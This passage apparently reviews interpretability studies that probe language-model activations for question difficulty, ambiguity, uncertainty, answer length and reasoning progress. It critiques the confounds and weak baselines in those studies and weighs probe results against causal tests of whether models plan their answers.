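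Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for a difficulty signal in individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its output to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, using problems from the DeepMath dataset. They then kept one head of the final layer at a time, set the others to zero, and measured how far the head's output pointed along the probe's direction. They called a head "hard" if it scored higher on the hardest problems than on the easiest, and "easy" if it scored lower.

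In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers identified heads 10 to 13 as easy heads and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 as hard heads. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, heads 10 to 13 were hard heads instead. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear pattern. When the researchers doubled the output of Qwen's hard heads and cut that of its easy heads to a tenth, the probe's estimate for the easiest problems, which are labeled 3, rose from 2.7 to 3.8. The opposite change lowered the estimate to 1.6.

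The method nearly guarantees those shifts, because the probe is a weighted sum of the final activation, which includes the head outputs, and Lee and colleagues chose the heads whose outputs moved that sum most. They recognised the problem and ran a second check with separate data and a new probe, comparing the chosen heads with random ones and with others of similar output size. Attempts to lower the difficulty estimate worked as predicted in the R1 model and in Llama. In Qwen, where the pattern had looked clearest, random heads lowered the estimate by 0.37 and the chosen heads by only 0.14. Attempts to raise the estimate didn't clearly beat the controls in any of the three models. Lee and colleagues describe the controls as having weaker or opposite effects, which doesn't match their Qwen results.

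It is also unclear whose difficulty the probe measures, because its labels came from a single language model. Lee and colleagues describe the labels as human annotations, but He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMath-103K*, obtained them by asking GPT-4o to rate each problem six times, using a guide written for people, and averaging the ratings. Ding and colleagues had found that rankings from an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, were not a reliable substitute for human rankings.

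The probes' predictions had Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 with the DeepMath labels. These fell to between 0.10 and 0.43 after controls for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its next token. On MATH, whose levels come from a different source, the same probes reached only 0.25 to 0.47. The signal probably does not originate in the final layer, because Civelli and colleagues could read difficulty almost as well from much earlier layers. Heads in the last layer may pass on or adjust an estimate formed in earlier layers.

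## Ambiguity in a question

A model can fail on an easy question because the user left out something they had in mind. A system that detected this from the model's activations on the prompt could ask for the missing detail before answering. It would have to distinguish an incomplete question from a gap in the model's knowledge, either of which can make the model's answers vary.

### Uncertainty in the question and in the model

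"What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" has two readings, so the answer could be an anagram or dyslexia. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, take this example from AmbigQA, a set of everyday questions that annotators checked for multiple answers. SituatedQA contains questions that depend on a time or location, such as "Who was the president in 1989?", which has only one reading but does not specify a place. "In which country is Vänern the largest lake?" is clear and has one answer, Sweden, but a small model may not know it.

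The first two questions create aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data can't remove. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) compares this to a fair coin, where no amount of data can improve on a 50 percent forecast. Only the user can say which country they meant. The question about Vänern creates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and disappears once the model learns the fact.

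A standard formula, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies to language models, divides the total uncertainty about an answer $y$ to a question $x$ into these two parts:

$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(y \mid x, \theta)\right] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, treated as uncertain. The first term is the average uncertainty within each plausible version of the model, and the second measures how much the versions' predictions differ. If two versions each split their probability evenly between two presidents, the whole bit is aleatoric. If one version puts all its probability on Sweden and the other puts all of it on Finland, the whole bit is epistemic. An ordinary language model has only one set of weights and may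 split its probability evenly in both cases. Its output entropy is then one bit in both, so researchers look for the difference in the activations.

Like difficulty, ambiguity can be defined for a question alone or for a question and a model together. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) defines world ambiguity as the number of correct answers a question has, and model ambiguity as the number of those answers a given model can produce. For example, the snake in *The Jungle Book* was voiced by Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. If a model knows only the later film, it can give only one of these answers when asked who voiced the snake, so the question's model ambiguity is one. On AmbigQA, larger models could produce more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

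Tang and colleagues estimate model ambiguity without using activations. They prompt the model to list possible answers and write a clarified question for each, then keep only the answers that the model reliably gives again when asked the matching clarified question. The ambiguity probes described below use labels for the question itself, so a high score doesn't mean that the model can produce more than one reading.

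### Ambiguity in one to three numbers

Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B on pairs of questions, each made up of an ambiguous question and a version with the missing detail added. One pair was "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" and the same question with "NBA" inserted. They used 400 training and 1,000 test questions of each kind.

Zhang and colleagues averaged the layer-14 activations over all tokens of the prompt and fitted a logistic probe to the averaged vector. They then ranked the vector's entries by the absolute value of their probe weights, added random noise to the top entries, and measured how far the probe's accuracy fell. The sharpest drops came from one entry in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama. They call these ambiguity-encoding neurons, although each is a single entry of the residual stream. They also fitted new probes to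 those entries alone.

| Model | Entries kept | AmbigQA, all entries | AmbigQA, kept entries | SituatedQA, all entries | SituatedQA, kept entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 90.7% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

A single entry of the activation vector, out of several thousand, does almost as well as the whole vector. The same entries performed best on both datasets, and probes fitted to them on one dataset also worked on the other. The competing methods scored between 47 and 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of them prompt the model to judge the question or to ask for clarification, and one measures how much the output entropy falls after the model rewrites the question. One of the prompts comes from *CLAM* (2022), where it reliably separated ambiguous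 from clear questions on other datasets.

### Is the probe measuring length?

The noise test is weak evidence about the model. Zhang and colleagues added the noise to the vector that the probe reads, and the model did not process the altered vector. If the noise in each entry has variance $\sigma^2$, then disturbing a set of entries $S$ adds random variation to the probe's score with variance

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{i \in S} w_i^2$$

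The entries with the largest weights therefore affect the score most, whatever they encode. The test shows only which entries the probe relies on. Zhang and colleagues used steering to investigate whether the model relies on them too.

Refitting is a better test because it shows that one to three entries are enough to tell the two sets of questions apart. But the sets differ in more than ambiguity. The clear questions are rewrites with added detail, so they tend to be longer and to contain more names, places and dates. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their probes with a surface baseline such as length or word counts. Probes that transfer between the datasets could still be detecting the added detail, since both datasets make questions clear by adding it.

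Averaging over tokens could even make a single entry measure question length. In many transformers, including Llama and Mistral models, a few entries take very large, nearly constant values at the first token of any prompt. If such an entry equals $M$ at the first token and is close to zero elsewhere, its average over $T$ tokens is about $M/T$. With $M = 300$, the average is 30 for a ten-token question and 20 for a fifteen-token question, so a threshold of 25 separates short questions from long ones.

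This would explain why so few entries suffice and why they are the same for both datasets. It would also fit how early the signal appears. Accuracy levelled off before layer 5 in all three models, and accuracy with the single Gemma entry passed 90 percent by layer 2. This is still a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by leaving the first token out of the average or by comparing the entry with $1/T$.

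Zhang and colleagues also checked for false alarms by running the small probes on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset that they treated as mostly unambiguous. The probes labelled 89 to 99 percent of the questions clear. But Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16 percent of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous. If that holds for the sample, the Mistral probe that labelled 98.5 percent clear missed at least nine in ten of the ambiguous questions. Quiz questions are also often long and detailed, so a probe that only detected length might also pass this check.

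Staliūnaitė and colleagues make a similar criticism of the rewritten questions, and note that a signal in the earliest layers more likely reflects wording than meaning. In their experiments, they kept the AmbigQA questions as people had asked them and predicted the annotators' labels. A probe on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of the answer, had an AUROC of 0.73. Their ambiguity classifiers for five models scored between 0.69 and 0.73. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to about 67 percent accuracy on balanced classes. Zhang and colleagues reported 91 to 95 percent. The two studies also used different token positions and labels, but much of the gap probably comes from the rewriting.

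Even so, 0.73 is well above chance, and measures based on the variation among sampled answers reached only about 0.54 on the same questions. Activations seem to contain some information about ambiguity that is missing from the sampled answers, though without a surface baseline it's hard to say how much of it comes from the questions' wording.

Rewriting also affects the results for medical questions. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make exam questions vaguer, mainly by removing clinical details or replacing them with general terms. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt then distinguished the originals from the vague versions with an AUROC between 0.86 and 1.00 across four models, including on datasets not used to train the probe. An AUROC close to 1 suggests an obvious difference between the two sets, and questions full of clinical detail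 should be easy to distinguish from vague rewrites. The paper compared the probe with other methods, but none was a surface baseline.

They also simulated a system that asks for clarification. When the probe flagged a vague question, they replaced it with the original, which raised the models' answer accuracy by about nine percentage points on average. But every question in this test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have done about as well. A real service would also receive clear questions, and the test did not measure the downside of interrupting those users.

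### Sentences that differ by one word

Changing a single word controls for length much better. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) makes small changes to 40 ambiguous sentences to produce a dataset of 1,529 sentences, 671 of them ambiguous. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is ambiguous because either person could have the telescope. The sentence stays ambiguous if "telescope" is replaced with "binoculars", but not if it is replaced with "book", because people don't use books to see things. Other sentences contain words with two meanings or phrases that sound alike.

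The researchers asked four models of about 7 billion parameters whether each sentence was ambiguous, using eight prompts. Average accuracy ranged from 36 to 53 percent on sentences like the telescope example, from 27 to 49 percent on double meanings and from 25 to 78 percent on sound-alikes. Gemma answered yes almost every time. Linear probes did much better on 142 variations of the telescope sentence. Their accuracy reached at least 90 percent from layer 5 onwards at the last noun and the final punctuation mark, and was 85 to 90 percent from layer 12 onwards at the end of the whole prompt, where the model begins its answer.

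However, in most of these sentences the last noun is the changed word and determines the label, so a probe could succeed just by detecting whether that noun is something people look through. That feature helps resolve this ambiguity, but it is much narrower than a general representation of ambiguity and would be useless for the question about the president. A fairer test would be to train the probe on the telescope sentences and apply it to the other types of ambiguity.

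The results at earlier tokens also suggest that the baseline accuracy is higher than 50 percent. Probes at the first noun and the verb reached 60 to 70 percent, although activations there can't reflect the last noun, which comes later. That accuracy must come from unequal class sizes or from differences in how the sentences begin. Karamolegkou and colleagues add that many of their original sentences are available online, and suggest that the models may partly rely on having memorised them.

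### Changing important words and comparing the answers

A detector can work without ambiguity labels by altering the question slightly and checking whether the answers change. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a language model to alter the question, because the model's paraphrase of an ambiguous question tends to keep only one reading, which removes the ambiguity before the detector can measure it. In one test, paraphrasing with a language model lowered AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637.

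Their main white-box method uses the model's internals only to decide which words to change. It computes how strongly the probability of the first answer token depends on each input token:

$$a_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} \log p(y^* \mid x) \right\rVert$$

Here $e_i$ is the starting vector of token $i$, and $y^*$ is the model's most likely first token. The method replaces each of the three highest-scoring words with up to four synonyms from a dictionary. It collects one answer to each altered question and five to the original, and treats disagreement among all these answers as a sign of ambiguity.

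This method had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.63 on two sets of text questions with three models, and between 0.59 and 0.71 on two sets of questions about images. A version with fixed rewriting rules and no access to the model's internals did slightly better on average with two of the three models, so the internal signal adds little here. For each model, the better version's average AUROC was only 0.04 to 0.08 higher than that of the best method that compares answers to the unaltered question. One of the text sets has only 200 questions, for which the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.04.

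The errors show why unstable answers are a poor measure of ambiguity. On one set of image questions, the rule-based version missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions, including 154 where the ambiguity was about which object the user meant. The model often chose one prominent object and kept to it however the question was worded. Of the 46 questions wrongly flagged as ambiguous, 22 were counting questions, where the model was probably unsure of the number even though the question was clear.

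### Probes for each kind of uncertainty

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in ordinary text, one token at a time. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", only one continuation is correct, while "Vänern is" could continue in many ways. No dataset labels every token with its kind of uncertainty, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They selected tokens where a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was unsure of the next token. If a LLaMA model with 30 or 65 billion parameters was nearly certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model was about as unsure as the small one, they labelled it aleatoric.

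Linear probes on the small model's activations predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles, and 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary proceedings and technical forums. To control for obvious shortcuts, Ahdritz and colleagues compared only tokens on which the small model had similar entropy, and balanced the two classes by the preceding token. The small model's entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.54.

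These controls make the result more convincing than results based on rewritten questions, but the figures of 0.93 and 0.94 come from an easier version of the task that leaves out intermediate cases. When those were included, accuracy fell from about 85 to 75 percent. The large model also lacks some knowledge, so some tokens labelled aleatoric depend on facts that neither model has learned. The researchers observed that epistemic tokens tend to be dates, names or technical terms, so the probe may have learned to detect that one of these comes next. This would help it predict whether the next token is knowable, even if the model doesn't represent its own ignorance.

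In a second test without any training, Ahdritz and colleagues put a possible continuation into the prompt and checked whether the model copied it. They expected a model to copy when it lacks knowledge but not when many continuations are valid. The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.71 with LLaMA models, but the test failed with Pythia models.

Semantic entropy applies to whole answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. To compute it, a researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

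$$H_{\mathrm{SE}} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.92 bits. It would be zero if all five answers were the same.

Sampling several answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low. They computed the labels from ten sampled answers per question, without needing to know the correct answers. The probes' AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95 on activations near the end of an answer, and only slightly lower on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

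To check whether the probe relied on shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had never seen such passages in training. The researchers found a shortcut in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. These questions allow few distinct answers and so tend to have low entropy, which means a probe can score well by recognising them.

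These probes also predicted wrong answers on new datasets better than probes trained on correctness, by 2 to 11 AUROC points out of 100. On familiar data, the two kinds of probe did about equally well. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is closer to the model's internal state than correctness, which depends on outside facts.

But semantic entropy doesn't distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. A model may alternate between two answers because it knows both *Jungle Book* films and both answers are valid, or because it knows neither film and is guessing. If a model always assumes the same film, its semantic entropy is zero even though the question is ambiguous. In the medical experiments, semantic entropy detected vague questions with an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.62. It also misses confident mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about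 common misconceptions, semantic entropy detects wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

*SEReDeEP* (2025) extends these probes to detect unsupported statements in answers based on retrieved documents. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) addresses a shortage of training examples, which arises because a good model makes few mistakes on easy questions. The researchers make a model unsure of easy questions, train a probe on the altered model, and then apply the probe to the original model on hard questions.

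*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) compares the entropy of the first answer token, which is already available from the model's output, with a probe trained to predict whether any of six sampled answers would be correct. Entropy was better at separating uncertain errors from confident ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87 compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. The probe was better once the comparison included questions that the model declined to answer. The more useful method therefore depends on the kind of failure a system needs to detect.

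### Using an ambiguity score to predict errors

Many systems treat varied answers as a warning that the model is probably wrong. The warning is less reliable for an ambiguous question, because several different answers may all be right. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty tracked errors closely on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They therefore trained one error predictor for each type and combined them:

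$$\hat c = (1 - \hat a)\,E_{\text{clear}}(x) + \hat a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}(x)$$

Here $\hat a$ is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous, and $x$ contains one or more measures of uncertainty. To evaluate the result, they had the system withhold the answers it rated most likely to be wrong. Their measure is 0 if this works no better than withholding answers at random and 1 if the system withholds every wrong answer before any correct one.

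For Qwen3-14B, when semantic entropy was the only measure of uncertainty, adding the ambiguity score raised the result from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. When all six measures were combined, the result rose only from 0.56 to 0.57 on AmbigQA and from 0.79 to 0.80 on TriviaQA.

Ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the gain on TriviaQA. When the researchers replaced the estimated ambiguity score with the ambiguity labels, the result with semantic entropy was only 0.67. With another measure of uncertainty, the estimated score raised the result from 0.20 to 0.57, while the labels left it at 0.20. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a continuous score carries more useful information than a yes-or-no label. Or their classifier may pick up signs of error directly, since its inputs come from the same model and the same answers. The TriviaQA labels also come from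 a language model, so some may be wrong. A control that gave the error predictor the classifier's inputs without training on ambiguity would show how much of the gain depends on ambiguity.

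## The length and content of an answer not yet written

Unlike ambiguity, which is a property of the question, length and the option finally chosen are properties of the answer. Their labels therefore have to come from answers the model has already written, as with success rates. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, measured several such properties and trained probes to predict them from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They chose properties that the first token of the answer doesn't reveal, because otherwise a probe could score well just by reading the model's prediction for the next token.

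The decoding method also affects the labels. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, so the prompt and the weights determine the whole answer and each prompt has exactly one label. The probe then tests how much of that answer the model has computed by the end of the prompt. If the model samples its tokens instead, the answer's length varies from run to run, and a probe on the prompt can at best predict a typical length.

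### Length, steps, animals and options

Dong and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, along with their base versions. For length, they counted the tokens in replies to general requests. For reasoning steps, they had the models solve mathematics problems in numbered steps. In the story task, a model read a story's opening sentence and added one introducing a new animal, which the probe had to pick from four candidates. In the multiple-choice task, the model gave a short explanation before choosing an answer to a commonsense question, and the probe had to predict the choice.

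The probes were MLPs with one hidden layer, and their scores stopped improving before that layer reached 128 units. Estimates of length and of the number of steps correlated strongly with the true values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. Probes for the animal and the chosen option did clearly better than random guessing in both types of model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) later repeated the animal experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. On Llama 3 8B, they got F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. Guessing among four equally common animals would give about 0.25. Scores for several Qwen3 models stayed below 0.5.

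Length and step count were easiest to read in the middle layers, while the animal and the option were easiest to read in later layers. Within a family, larger models gave better probes, but size didn't predict how models from different families ranked.

The probes also worked on other datasets for the same task, such as a second collection of stories. Their length estimates still correlated strongly with the true lengths but were less accurate, as one would expect if the ranking of answers by length transfers better than the scale. For example, a probe trained on requests that call for long replies will tend to overestimate the length of short replies, even if it ranks them correctly.

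Some of these targets may depend less on text not yet written than they appear to. In one of the multiple-choice questions, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and "populated areas" is among the options. A model can solve this while reading the prompt, so the probe may be detecting an answer that the model has already reached and will explain afterwards. In the story task, the opening sentence may make some animals more likely than others. A surface baseline fitted to the opening sentences would show how much of the probe's score could come from their wording alone.

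Dong and colleagues also applied the animal probe at evenly spaced points in the answer, up to the word before the animal. Accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. A probe for whether the model would answer a medical exam question correctly showed the same pattern. They interpret the dip as a phase in which the model concentrates on the next few words, between an early outline and a final refinement. But they trained these probes on activations from the end of the prompt, which differ from activations in the middle of a sentence, so the information could still be there in a form that these probes can't detect. Training a new probe for each point would distinguish the two explanations.

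### How many tokens remain

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, studied length in more detail, with linear probes and at every token of the answer. If an answer has $T$ tokens, including the marker that ends it, the number remaining after token $t$ is

$$r_t = T - t$$

They compared three ways of estimating $r_t$. The constant estimate is the dataset's median remaining count, used at every position. The countdown estimates the full length once, from the last token of the prompt, and subtracts one for each token written. The renewed estimate comes from a probe that reads the activations at every token, so it can rise or fall. *OUTLETS* (2026), a study of length prediction for systems that serve many users, calls estimates from the prompt static and estimates updated during the answer dynamic.

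Suppose an answer has 4, 3, 2 and 1 tokens remaining at successive positions. A countdown that starts too high might give 9, 8, 7 and 6, which is five tokens too many at every position. Estimating again at each position might give 6, 3, 4 and 1, which is erratic but has a mean absolute error of only one token.

Merzouk and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to seven datasets. In two of the datasets, each prompt is an instruction to count up or down to a given number. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean absolute errors in tokens were as follows.

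| Dataset | Constant | Countdown | Renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 151 | 123 | 110 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 172 | 123 | 124 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 188 | 129 | 131 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 61 | 61 | 50 |
| Counting up | 118 | 30 | 34 |
| Counting down | 118 | 5 | 4 |

The renewed estimate beat the constant in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of them, so in most cases the activations during an answer contain information about its length that the estimate from the prompt lacked. The countdown won by more than a token in five cases. It has the advantage of receiving the exact number of tokens written so far, which the renewed probe has to recover from the activations.

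On TriviaQA, the countdown was no better than the constant, even though the estimate of total length from the prompt had an error of 44 tokens, compared with 58 for the median. The averages in the table give every token equal weight, so an answer of 400 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 40. The probe probably underestimates the long answers.

Part of the improvement from 70 to 44 tokens on GSM8K comes from counting the tokens already written, which requires no activations. A countdown from the dataset's median length would show how much, but Merzouk and colleagues don't report one. The start of an answer gives a cleaner measure of what the activations at the end of the prompt contribute, because counting can't help there. At that point, guessing the median length is off by 59 tokens on average, and the probe is off by 42.

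About half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median length can be achieved from the text alone. A ridge regression on the prompt's length and word counts had an error of 50.5 tokens, 8 fewer than guessing the median, while the probe's error of 42 tokens was 16 fewer. Answer length also varies by chance, which limits how accurately any method can predict it from the prompt. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 35 tokens on average, so much of the probe's remaining error is probably unavoidable.

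In another control, Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe on remaining-token counts shuffled within each answer, so it could learn how long an answer was but not where each token came in it. Its error was 68 tokens, barely better than the constant. The renewed probe's advantage over the constant must therefore come mostly from tracking position within the answer.

All these figures exclude answers that reached the 1,024-token limit. This removed less than 1 percent of Llama's answers on GSM8K but about a third on OpenThoughts, so the results provide little evidence about the longest reasoning.

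### Which probes transfer

Probes often failed on datasets other than the one they were trained on, especially if they were trained on counting tasks. Merzouk and colleagues compared each transferred probe with the new dataset's own constant estimate. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat that estimate in 29 of 44 cases, but those trained on counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. In both of those cases, a probe trained on counting up was tested on counting down.

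They suggest that length in the counting tasks depends only on the number in the prompt. A probe can score well there by detecting any direction related to that number, which may not predict the length of an explanation. Natural-language prompts differ in many ways, so a probe has to find something that predicts length across all of them.

But a probe can beat the constant and still predict poorly. A Llama probe trained on OpenThoughts had an error of 100 tokens on counting up, compared with 118 for the constant and 35 for a probe trained on that task. On GSM8K its error was 108, worse than the constant's 70. Some of these failures may again be failures of scale, which rank correlations like those of Dong and colleagues would reveal.

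### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models sometimes reach an answer, then write "Wait" and start checking it. An estimate of the remaining length should rise at that point if it responds to what the model is doing. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, because the larger models almost never wrote "Wait" on GSM8K.

The word "Wait" occurred 55 times in 1,287 answers. The updated estimate of the number of tokens remaining rose by 73 on average at these points and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions in other answers. In one example, selected as an illustration, the model had just written a final answer in bold, and the estimate rose from 71 tokens to 277 at "Wait". About 800 tokens remained.

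The researchers caution that the probe may be responding to the word itself. In the training data, "Wait" comes before long stretches of further text, so a linear probe could learn to add about 70 tokens to its estimate whenever the word appears. Their comparison matched position and the size of the probe's errors, but not which token it was. Comparing different occurrences of "Wait" could help separate the explanations by showing whether the estimate rises more when more text follows.

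The illustrated example also shows a limit of the estimate. Just before the model wrote "Wait", the estimate ranged from 6 to 71 remaining tokens, but the model went on to write 800 more. The estimate reflected this longer continuation only after the model had written "Wait".

### Whose length does the probe predict?

An estimate made at the end of the prompt may reflect the problem more than the model that will answer it. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) ran prompts through a frozen Qwen3-4B without generating any text, and used its activations to predict how many tokens other models would generate. The other models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models at different levels of reasoning effort.

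On LiveCodeBench programming problems, the probes explained 71 to 75 percent of the variance in the logarithm of answer length. The probes can do this because the models tend to write long answers to the same problems. In repeated samples, 71 to 99 percent of the variance was between problems, and the rest was between answers to the same problem. With one exception, the lengths of the other models' answers explained 42 to 96 percent of the variance in a given model's lengths. Ishraq and colleagues similarly found that activations from four models predicted one Qwen model's token counts about equally well.

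Difficulty only partly explains an answer's length. Milios and Pal measured each problem's difficulty by how often the other models solved it. This measure explained about half of the variance in length on LiveCodeBench but less than a fifth on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro. The probes also predicted length less well on MMLU-Pro. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they explained only 26 percent of the variance, although 92 percent of the variance was between questions and therefore predictable in principle.

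These results make it hard to treat an estimate made at the end of the prompt as a decision the model has made about its own answer, because we wouldn't expect a different model's activations to contain that decision. The same argument doesn't apply to estimates made once the answer is under way, since those can also reflect what the model has written so far.

A diffusion language model drafts all positions of a reply together and then refines them, so its estimate of the reply's length can be read from the output without a probe. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a request for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis. After one refinement step, the model assigned a probability near 1 to every position beyond 55 being empty, and the finished reply had 50 tokens. A standard transformer outputs only the next token, so its output has no place for such an estimate.

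Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *LARFT* that ordinary models miss requested lengths, such as exactly 100 words, because they have no internal representation of length. The probe results are compatible with those failures, since an estimate that is off by 37 tokens on a typical mathematics answer is well above chance but far too imprecise to hit an exact word count.

### Progress through a chain of reasoning

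A user waiting on a reasoning model may find the share of work already done more useful than the number of tokens left. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) defined progress at token $k$ of an $m$-token reasoning trace as $k/m$. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and trained linear probes to predict the bin from a single activation, using three small reasoning models.

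The best probes predicted the correct bin 30 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Most wrong predictions were close to the correct bin. For Qwen3-4B, the average error was 1.1 bins, or about 11 percentage points of progress, and confidence was highest near the beginning and end of a trace.

On traces of more than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers had kept out of training, accuracy fell from 36 to 21 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 31 to 13 percent for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics. A probe that partly measures the number of tokens so far would fail in this way, because it would place token 15,000 near the end, as in the training traces, even when the trace was twice as long.

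Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested six probes that use Qwen3-0.6B's activations to estimate how much of a trace the model has completed. On benchmark problems with traces of up to 16,000 tokens, the best probe had an average error of 19 percentage points. Dividing the number of tokens so far by the dataset's average trace length, which requires no activations, gave an error of 24 points, and three of the six probes did worse than that. The researchers warn that their probes may reflect token position and typical trace length, and that the results don't establish that a model tracks its progress towards a solution.

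Chance explains only part of the error. To measure its effect, the researchers stopped traces at random points and sampled eight continuations from each. For Qwen3-4B, the progress implied by these continuations varied by less than 3 percentage points on average. The labels are therefore fairly stable, and a better estimator could in principle have an error well below 11 points.

Others draw stronger conclusions from related evidence. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) conclude in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning* that models internally track their progress through a chain of thought. Rufail, Huang and colleagues report in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* that activations in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen models trace exactly one turn of a spiral over a reasoning chain. They found the spiral with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which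 the activations vary most. That method also tends to produce smooth waves from a random walk, so the spiral alone is weak evidence of a progress signal.

### Is it planning?

Dong and colleagues call their finding "response planning" and define a model as planning if a probe on the prompt's activations can predict a property of the whole answer at a non-trivial level. They note that the first token doesn't reveal these properties and that the probes carry over to new datasets. They also argue that the signal builds up through the layers, which suggests to them that the model computes it and that it isn't a simple statistical correlation with the input. They leave open whether the model's answer depends on this signal.

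There is a theoretical reason to expect a model's activations to carry information about an answer it has not yet written. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites a proof that training a model to predict the next token is equivalent to training it on whole sequences. But the paper also notes that most experiments find only short-range planning when models write.

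Hanna and Ameisen object that predicting an output doesn't show that the model planned it. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many later tokens, although producing the sequence takes no planning. They propose calling it planning only when an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to prepare a context in which it fits.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs to represent the noun in advance. In Qwen3-14B, they found internal features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where the model had failed made it more likely.

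The results for the animal stories were much worse on a causal test. Hanna and Ameisen took two prompts that led to different animals and copied all the activations at the last token of one prompt into the other. If the choice of animal were stored there, the story should have switched to the other animal. This happened in fewer than 10 percent of cases for every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change. They add that the text before the animal is rarely specific to it. For example, a "small, curious" creature could be a fox, a squirrel or a puppy.

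This is good evidence that the activations the probe read did not determine the animal. It doesn't exclude a plan stored elsewhere, because the model could still attend to every earlier token of the original prompt. But a simpler explanation for the probe's success is that the opening sentence influences both the activations at the end of the prompt and, separately, the model's later choice of animal.

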